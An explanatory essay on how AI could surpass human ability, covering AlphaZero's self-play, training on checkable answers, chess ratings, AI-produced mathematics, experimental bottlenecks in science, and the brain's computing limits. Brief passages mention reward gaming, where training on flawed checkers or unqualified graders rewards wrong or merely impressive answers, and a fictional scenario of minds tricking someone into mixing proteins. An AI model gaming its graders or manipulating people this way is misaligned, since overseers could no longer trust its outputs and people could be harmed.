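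Models can combine human knowledge in other ways. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact agreed while the rest made scattered errors. A model can also benefit because people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model that imitates typical legal writing is mostly imitating lawyers. A model can also combine facts known by different people. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, the model may be able to say where the company's founder was born, although neither expert could.

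Connecting facts in this way might lead to real discoveries, since nobody has read everything, but somebody must already have written the facts down. Imitation can take a model past any individual, and perhaps past most teams, but it is hard to see how imitation alone could take it far beyond what people collectively know.

### Learning from self-play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself.

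AlphaZero uses a neural network that starts with random settings. When the network receives a position, it produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the game's final result. The program then searches ahead, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. This gives a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess. At the end of the game the result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

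(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large settings. The first term is smaller when the network predicts the result accurately, and the second is smaller when its first guess agrees with the search. A better network then guides a better search, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

The quality of human play does not limit this process, because the rules decide who has won and AlphaZero always has an opponent of its own strength. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero could not search every line of play, but it was much better than Stockfish at choosing which ones to examine.

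According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. However, DeepMind trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go, so no copy could play all three.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Most useful tasks aren't games, but many have answers that a program can check. A developer can have a language model attempt a mathematical problem many times, check each answer automatically, and adjust the model so that the reasoning in its successful attempts becomes more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were early models trained this way. Tests can check code, and a program called Lean can verify every logical step of a proof written in its formal language.

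This method can take a model beyond its teachers because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes longer. Similarly, a developer can train a model on problems that nobody at the company could solve, if a program can recognise a correct solution.

The model has to succeed occasionally to learn. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, 1,000 attempts give it about a 63% chance of at least one success. If its chance is one in a billion, the same number of attempts will almost never produce one. AlphaZero avoided this difficulty by playing against itself, because even a terrible player wins about half its games against an equally terrible opponent. Mathematicians can't supply an endless series of problems that are always slightly too hard for the model,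 so developers have to look for suitable ones. They also need a reliable way to check answers, because if the checking program accepts wrong ones, training will teach the model to produce them.

### The size of the lead in chess

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, which they calculate from the results of games. If a player's opponent has a rating D points higher, the player's expected score per game is

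E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players have an expected score of 50%, and a player who is 400 points behind has one of 9%. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner at around 1000, a strong club player at 1800, and the best programs above 3600. The highest rating that any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

At a gap of 700 points, the best human's expected score would be 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.7%. That is equivalent to three or four draws in 100 games, with no wins. The gap is more than a third of the distance from a beginner to Carlsen, so there was a lot of room to improve on the best humans.

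The exact figure is uncertain because the top programs now play almost entirely against one another, so few games connect their ratings to those of people. Elo ratings also don't measure how close the programs are to perfect play. Many experts believe chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws between strong players compress the scale. For instance, AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish without losing a game, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 points.

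The best programs are so far ahead partly because searching slightly deeper makes them much stronger. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points. In Go, the gain was 246 points. By this estimate, a thousandfold increase in computing power, which lets a chess program search only two to four moves deeper, adds about 730 points, roughly the best programs' lead over Carlsen.

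However, programs with more computing power also tended to be newer and have better software, so the estimate probably counts some of the gains from software as gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues mention a study which found that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary computer from 1994, though IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him several years later.

People have improved at chess by practising with these programs. Stafford describes a 2020 study by Strittmatter and colleagues, who used Stockfish to judge moves from 125 years of professional games. The share of optimal moves rose steadily, and it rose faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn from computers at home. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people become more capable as their tools improve. But the programs improved faster, and unaided players remain hundreds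 of rating points behind them.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is a better test than chess of AI's ability to go beyond human knowledge, because a mathematician may need an idea that nobody has had. Progress on problems with known answers has been very fast. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

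In the meantime, Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But the corrections can't explain most of the improvement. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to answer correctly, excluding them would raise a score of 5% to only about 9%.

These problems already had known answers. To go beyond every mathematician, a model would have to solve problems that nobody has solved, and this is surprisingly hard to verify. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called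 this "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had done a useful literature search that found existing papers he had missed.

A year later, the claims were much larger. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts contain claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. They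 also contain a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s.

Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of this. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only the errors that OpenAI found in a day. An independent group of mathematicians that advised the company on the release said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse the findings.

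Lean's verification is strong evidence that a proof contains no logical mistakes. It cannot show that the result is new or important, and someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians asked. The Erdős episode is a good reason to check for novelty as well as correctness.

In September, OpenAI separately claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions and is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company says its model developed the solution in about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who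 had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation were true, the result would be much weaker evidence of what the model can do without human help.

If even just the formally verified results are correct and new, there is a lot of room to surpass people at proving theorems, because a model found in hours what no mathematician had found. How much room is harder to say, because some open problems have resisted decades of effort while others have attracted little attention. Results on the famous problems are therefore the strongest evidence. The model also failed often. If each family of results answers one problem, more than nine in ten of the problems led to nothing that OpenAI thought worth publishing. Still, a mathematician who solved even one in ten of the open problems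 they tried would be extraordinary.

### Decades, hours and months

The time machines have taken to pass people varies from decades to hours, depending on the task and on when the clock starts.

| Task | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, all programs | A program plays full games at a novice level (1957) | Deep Blue beats the world champion (1997) | 40 years |
| Chess, AlphaZero | Random play | Passes Stockfish | 4 hours |
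| Shogi, AlphaZero | Random play | Passes Elmo, the champion program | Under 2 hours |
| Go, AlphaZero | Random play | Passes the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 8 hours |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs improved by about 38 Elo points a year. At that rate, a program would need about eight years to go from 2500, the usual standard for a grandmaster, to 2795, Kasparov's rating when he lost to Deep Blue. Machines were therefore weaker than experts for decades but took only a few years to pass through the range of expert ability.

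Even people who followed computer chess closely misjudged how soon machines would beat the best players. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites the chess master David Levy, who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won that match by only 4–2, and he lost the rematch the following year. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a century or longer to beat people at Go, but it took 19 years.

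People could still help chess programs as partners after Kasparov's defeat, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* estimates that this ended around 2013.

AlphaZero's four hours of training are a misleading guide to how quickly AI can learn a skill. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the training games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years. AlphaZero had processed about 1.2 billion positions in training by the time it passed Stockfish. A person who studied one position every second without sleeping would need 39 years to see as many.

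The four hours also leave out the earlier research. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, which came after the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. All three depended on decades of work on neural networks, search and computer chips, so nobody could have started the same training run in 1997. But once this research existed, DeepMind could apply it to shogi in under two hours without redesigning anything.

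How quickly AI could pass people at a new task therefore depends on whether existing methods work on it. If they do, the delay is the length of a training run. Otherwise, people have to find a better method first, which has often taken years but could be faster if AI can speed up the research. The 14 months on FrontierMath include both kinds of delay, since developers released several generations of models in that time and improved their methods from one generation to the next.

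### Work without checkable answers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence, because machines win at chess through speed, which few real tasks require.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that speed does not explain AI's success at proving theorems or predicting protein shapes. It says humans had levelled off at about 40% accuracy in protein prediction before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier predictions also came largely from computer programs, so this mainly compares an old method with a new one, but it still suggests that more than speed was involved. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing power improved protein predictions by only 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. If the 40% and 90% figures are on a similar scale, closing the gap through computing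 power alone would have taken about 30 million times more of it.

If speed means only quick reactions, it can't explain why computers win at chess, because grandmasters lose to programs even when they have hours to think. In a broader sense, every advantage of a computer is an advantage in speed, because a person with enough time and paper could carry out every calculation that AlphaZero makes. But speed in that sense matters for any task where more thinking leads to a better answer, including much of science and engineering.

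Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about feedback. AlphaZero could play millions of games because losing a game does no harm and a computer can simulate chess perfectly. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and the new data improved the software. They point out that this took more than two decades, instead of the few hours AlphaZero needed, because a car that makes mistakes on a real road can kill someone. They expect the same difficulty with AI agents that book travel or deal with customers. Mistakes there are less serious but still too expensive to make millions of times, and much of the knowledge the work requires isn't written down.

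The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Driving therefore doesn't require two decades of practice, and an AI system that learned as efficiently as a teenager wouldn't need so many real-world trials. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the delay is permanent, but it depends on AI learning far more from each example than AlphaZero did. Teenagers also start lessons with 16 years of experience of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do.

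Another objection is that tests with clear answers measure the wrong thing. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam in 2023, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this reveals little about whether it could practise law. Much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing legal filings, has no single correct answer, and good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the easier a skill is to test automatically, the less likely the test is to resemble professional work.

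OpenAI's manuscripts are an informal test of whether skill at work a program can check carries over to work it can't. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but only a reader can judge whether it is clear. In Information Age, a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Had he received it as a journal editor, the colleague said, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it readable. If these cases are typical, the model became extremely good at finding proofs without becoming equally good at explaining them. But this evidence is anecdotal, and OpenAI may have put little effort into the writing.

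People also chose the problems. Mathematicians value a result partly for the questions it raises and the techniques it introduces, and no program can check whether a question is worth asking. Progress has also been uneven. Fixed rules still beat most of the models in Shi and colleagues' simulation of a vending-machine business in the same year that other models were solving research-level mathematics.

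Developers can still train models on work that has no answer key by having people, or other AI models, grade it. This should work as long as the graders can recognise work better than their own, as a restaurant critic can judge a meal without being able to cook it. It becomes risky when they can't, because training then rewards whatever impresses them. A chess program that plays badly loses the game, but a bad business plan could earn high marks for years before anyone discovered the mistake.

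## What can only be learned from the world

Mathematicians can check a proof by reasoning alone, but nobody can find out whether a drug works just by reasoning. Often several answers fit everything observed so far, and people can't tell which is true by thinking more about the same observations.

Suppose someone suspects that a coin is slightly biased, without knowing which way, and it in fact lands heads 51% of the time. After n flips, it will have produced 0.01n more heads on average than a fair coin, while luck typically moves the number of heads by about 0.5√n. The bias is therefore larger than the typical effect of luck by a factor of

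0.01n / 0.5√n = 0.02√n

To have only a 5% chance of calling a fair coin biased and an 80% chance of detecting this bias, the observer needs a factor of about 2.8, which requires (2.8/0.02)², or about 20,000 flips. Background knowledge helps a little, since someone who already knew that the coin couldn't favour tails would need only about 15,500. For that person, each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 1.02, and each tail multiplies them by 0.98. If they start out thinking there's a 50% chance that the coin is biased and see 51 heads in 100 flips, they should raise that to 50.5%, however intelligent they are.

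This limit differs from the irreducible error in forecasting. Enough flips of a slightly biased coin will reveal the bias, but nobody will ever predict the next flip much better than chance.

### What a good experimenter can change

An intelligent observer could look for a faster experiment than flipping the coin. If the coin is bent, for example, it might land heads 60% of the time when someone spins it on its edge. About 200 spins would then be enough to detect the bias, because a bias ten times larger takes about a hundredth as much data to detect. If there is no better experiment, 1,000 people could each flip an identical coin 20 times and finish in a couple of minutes.

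Better design can save even more time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and each test takes a day. Testing them one by one takes about 500 days on average. Testing a mixture of 500 samples shows which half contains the virus, and repeating this on smaller and smaller halves finds the infected sample in ten days. An even faster method is to number the samples in binary, with ten digits each, and make ten mixtures. The first contains part of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second part of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests can run at once, and the results give the infected sample's number after one day. But no plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

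That plan works because the experimenter knows every question in advance. In much of science, the result of one experiment determines what to ask next, so the experiments have to happen in sequence. A project might take 20 rounds, each with a month of thinking and a month in the laboratory, for a total of 40 months. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to 20 months. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only four rounds, the project would take four months, a tenth of the original time. How much AI could speed up science therefore depends on how many rounds are necessary, which nobody knows for most problems.

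### Physics from three frames of video

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes an extreme claim about how much an intelligence could learn from very little data. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second, and after a month and a half people have received a picture of about four million bits. After three such pictures, ten years apart, they have a good theory of how objects move in the five-dimensional universe that the pictures come from.

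Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and updates the weights after each observation. It would require unlimited computing power. He points out that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that people learn far more slowly than this. He is right that the limit can be far above human performance, but real data can also provide much less information than the limit allows.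 For example, the result of a coin flip is one bit of data, but it carries less than a thousandth of a bit of information about whether the coin is biased.

Bayes' rule shows when thinking about the data stops helping. For theories A and B and data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = P(A)/P(B) × P(D|A)/P(D|B)

The last ratio compares how strongly each theory predicted the data. If both predicted it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by very roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a billionth of a metre, whereas one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. The frames therefore can't change the odds, and the simpler theory remains more probable.

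titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, wrote a detailed reply in 2023. titotal accepts that the first few frames would be very informative. A superintelligence could work out from them that objects exist in three dimensions, and then that the apple falls with constant acceleration. But the 2,001st frame would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

The video would also contain misleading evidence about gravity. Two apples attract each other, but if they fall side by side, they accelerate downwards at the same rate and don't visibly move together, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, the attraction is about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. (titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small, but the argument still holds.) Measuring such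 a small force takes a deliberate experiment, and in the 1790s Henry Cavendish needed a massive lead ball, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. The correct explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The video might not even show a world with gravity. titotal illustrates the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics.

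titotal and Yudkowsky partly talk past each other. titotal takes the claim to be that a superintelligence would give the right theories a high probability, but Yudkowsky says only that it would have general relativity under consideration. That weaker claim is more plausible than titotal allows. Einstein himself was inspired by the thought that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, which is the spaceship theory in another form. A mind that noticed everything falling at the same rate might well consider whether gravity is a property of space and time. It would still need to observe something like the slow drift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century, to find out whether the idea was right.

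Even in the story, the humans depend on experiments. They contact the aliens who sent the pictures, read the aliens' physics papers, and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. They then trick someone into mixing vials of proteins. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think roughly 60 billion times faster. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, criticises stories about superintelligences that learn impossible amounts from almost no data. It also rejects the opposite argument, that neural networks can't lead to human-level AI because they need so much more data than people.

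Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees in *LLMs can't jump* that a great theory can come from scarce data, and uses general relativity as the main example. But Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for inventing new explanations, although they are very good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts don't refute this, because most of them prove or disprove statements that people had already proposed. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a better check: giving an AI system only what people knew before an insight such as relativity, and seeing whether it has the same insight. Today's models were trained on countless explanations of relativity, so researchers would have to train a new model on older writing, and there is much less of that.

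### "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay published on The Technium. He imagines that an AI system more intelligent than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems. He doesn't think anyone could learn how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and he argues that even physicists 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

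A superintelligence might simulate the experiments instead. Kelly argues in his 2017 essay on The Technium that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that researchers then have to check it against reality, which can't be sped up. This is true, but it matters less than he suggests, because researchers can do without many experiments once they know what they can safely ignore. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses centuries ahead in seconds, using models that leave out nearly everything about the planets except their masses and motions. Kelly's argument is much stronger in biology, where researchers mostly don't yet know what they can ignore.

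Protein folding partly supports Kelly's position and partly weakens it. The scenario he mocks begins with an AI system that solves the protein folding problem in a few hours and then orders custom proteins by email. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, so the first step was less absurd than it seemed. But AlphaFold had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over about 50 years. It got far more out of this data than biologists had expected, but it could not have been built without it.

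Kelly accepts that AI could greatly speed up science and mainly denies that discoveries would be instant. His conclusion that people "can relax" doesn't follow, because even if experiments limited AI to ten times the normal pace, a century of progress would take only a decade.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates roughly that pace. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the view that it would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little.

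Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence is worth little when something else is scarce. He lists five things that can limit its value:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- a lack of data
- complexity, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
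- the laws of physics

Of these limits, only the laws of physics are absolute. Most of the others weaken with time, because an intelligent system can look for ways around them. For instance, it might develop a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

He guesses that AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these are new ways to measure or alter living things. The same small group of researchers often makes several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the length of experiments. He also thinks many of these discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, took 25 years to become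 a gene-editing tool.

The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. Biologists found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew that they belonged to an immune system until the mid-2000s. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Much of the delay therefore came before anyone knew there was an immune system to repurpose. But researchers found the crucial clue, that pieces of the bacterial DNA matched the DNA of viruses, by searching sequence databases. A more intelligent reader of the same databases might have seen it sooner, but would still have needed the later experiments.

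Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. Both would be at least 100 times the normal pace. The two views are consistent if some experiments must be done in sequence, which sets a minimum delay, while much other work can be done in parallel.

He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. As in the coin example, smaller effects take more data to detect. If a drug raises a patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 51%, researchers need about 39,000 patients in each group to detect the effect, with the same error rates as before. If it raises the chance to 80%, they need about 40. A system that designs more effective drugs therefore needs less data to show that they work. But rare side effects still take many patients to detect, and long-term effects take years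 to appear.

Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei was too cautious. One objected that he assumes AI will stay slightly above the best humans for years instead of becoming far more intelligent. Another doubted that anyone could be sure the bottlenecks were unavoidable. A third suggested that humanlike robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than people do, though the robots would mainly speed up the handling of samples and wouldn't make cells grow faster. In a footnote, Amodei says he expects AI to improve itself but thinks the other limits will make this matter less than people imagine. Neither side has much evidence about what a far more intelligent system could do.

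Amodei doesn't appear to have revised his estimate. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which is mostly about risks, repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the caveat that the response time of the physical world may limit it. The essay also says that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, but this concerns when rapid progress would begin, not how fast biology would then advance.

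### How much practice a learner needs

The need to learn from mistakes with serious consequences also limits how quickly AI can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor blame it for the slow progress of self-driving cars. *Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take-off* argues that AI systems do well when plenty of data already exists, as with text, or when they can generate it themselves, as AlphaGo did. It adds that neither may be true of learning to deal with people in real life.

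The AI Futures Project's reply, that teenagers learn to drive in tens of hours, is about data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. Current AI learns very little from each one. A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than 100,000 times as many. People have the advantage of seeing and touching what the words refer to, and evolution has shaped their brains to learn from the world. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so most of what an adult knows can't have been inherited. AI could therefore become much more data-efficient, though no method can reliably distinguish the 51% coin from a fair one in ten flips.

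Teaching a car to drive is also quicker than proving that it drives safely. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. Cars with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a company would need to see no deaths over that distance to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than average. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take almost 14 years to drive that far, and 10,000 cars would take 50 days. The number of miles doesn't depend on how intelligent the car is. Engineers can judge safety sooner from minor crashes, which are far more common, but only if these are a good guide to fatal ones.

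We let teenagers drive without any such proof, even though American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Even if AI learned to drive as quickly as a teenager, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about how long companies will take to put AI into dangerous jobs, because regulators and customers may demand evidence that can only be gathered by using it.

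### AI in the laboratory

Recent experiments suggest which parts of science AI is speeding up. In February 2025, Google announced AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating language models that proposes hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. They had spent about a decade on the problem and had not yet published their answer. Within two days, the system ranked the same answer first: the DNA attaches itself to the tails of various viruses that infect bacteria. But the system had access to a 2023 paper by the team, which showed that this DNA takes tails from viruses. Combining existing findings is useful, but the system did none of the experiments that confirmed the answer, so we can't conclude that it did ten years of work in two days.

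In May 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse described a system called Robin that took part in more of the process. Robin searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping cells in the retina clear away debris. It then suggested drugs to test, analysed the results and chose the next experiments, while people did the laboratory work. The best candidate was ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months, but it tested the drug only on cells in a dish. A clinical trial is needed to find out whether ripasudil helps patients. The trial would have to follow them while the disease progresses, and Robin can't speed that up.

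An experiment that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 shows how many tests can run in parallel. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. The model designed the mixtures, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. In six rounds, it tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier method. The task suited this approach because each reaction takes hours and a machine can measure the yield. The team optimised the process for a single protein, and people still had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures.

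The delays are longest for new medicines. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, and the company announced the candidate in early 2021. Results from the first trial to measure benefits in patients appeared in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups and mainly tested safety, so the company still needs larger and longer trials to show that the drug works. Even if AI had chosen the target and designed the drug in an afternoon, patients would have received it only about a year and a half sooner.

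## How much room remains in hardware and software

Clinical trials and experiments slow down AI that studies the world, but developers can improve AI itself without waiting for them by building better computers and writing better programs. The human brain is a natural reference point for how much computers and programs could improve, since it is the only known machine that can do everything a human mind does.

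### The brain as a computer

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a laptop, but how much computing it does with that power is much less certain. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* and concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are probably enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software.

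Carlsmith's main estimate counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. He thinks each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He also scaled up from artificial networks that do part of the brain's work. This gives a similar range for networks that recognise images and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for those that imitate the retina, though he gives them less weight. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second.

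These figures estimate what would be enough, and a better design might need far less. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that a certain number of bricks is enough to span the river, but not whether fewer would do. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷. If his central estimate is right, people have had hardware as powerful as a brain for years but have lacked the software.

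Electronic parts are also about a million times faster than neurons, both in how many steps they take per second and in how fast their signals travel. In *Brain Efficiency*, the blogger Jacob Cannell notes that neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Chips take about a billion steps a second, and signals in their wires travel at roughly half the speed of light.

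An electronic brain wouldn't necessarily think a million times faster than a biological one. Cannell calculates that a brain-like circuit running at a billion steps a second would need about 10 megawatts, and that in a space the size of a brain it would become hotter than the surface of the Sun. Engineers could spread the circuit out to cool it, but its signals would then have further to travel. Memory is another obstacle. A graphics chip from 2021 can do about as much arithmetic as a brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory, so it would take about 1,000 chips to hold one brain-sized network. Those chips could then run 1,000 copies of the network at once, so with hardware like this it is easier to get many minds than one extremely fast one.

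### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the memory can become more orderly in this way only if its surroundings become less so. The minimum energy is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that used 20 watts and wasted none of it could therefore erase

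20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

bits a second. An arithmetic operation usually erases several bits. Carlsmith estimates that 20 watts would allow about 10²¹ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁹ if the machine multiplied in the way today's chips do. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵, an ideal computer of this kind could do between 10,000 and a million times as much with the same power.

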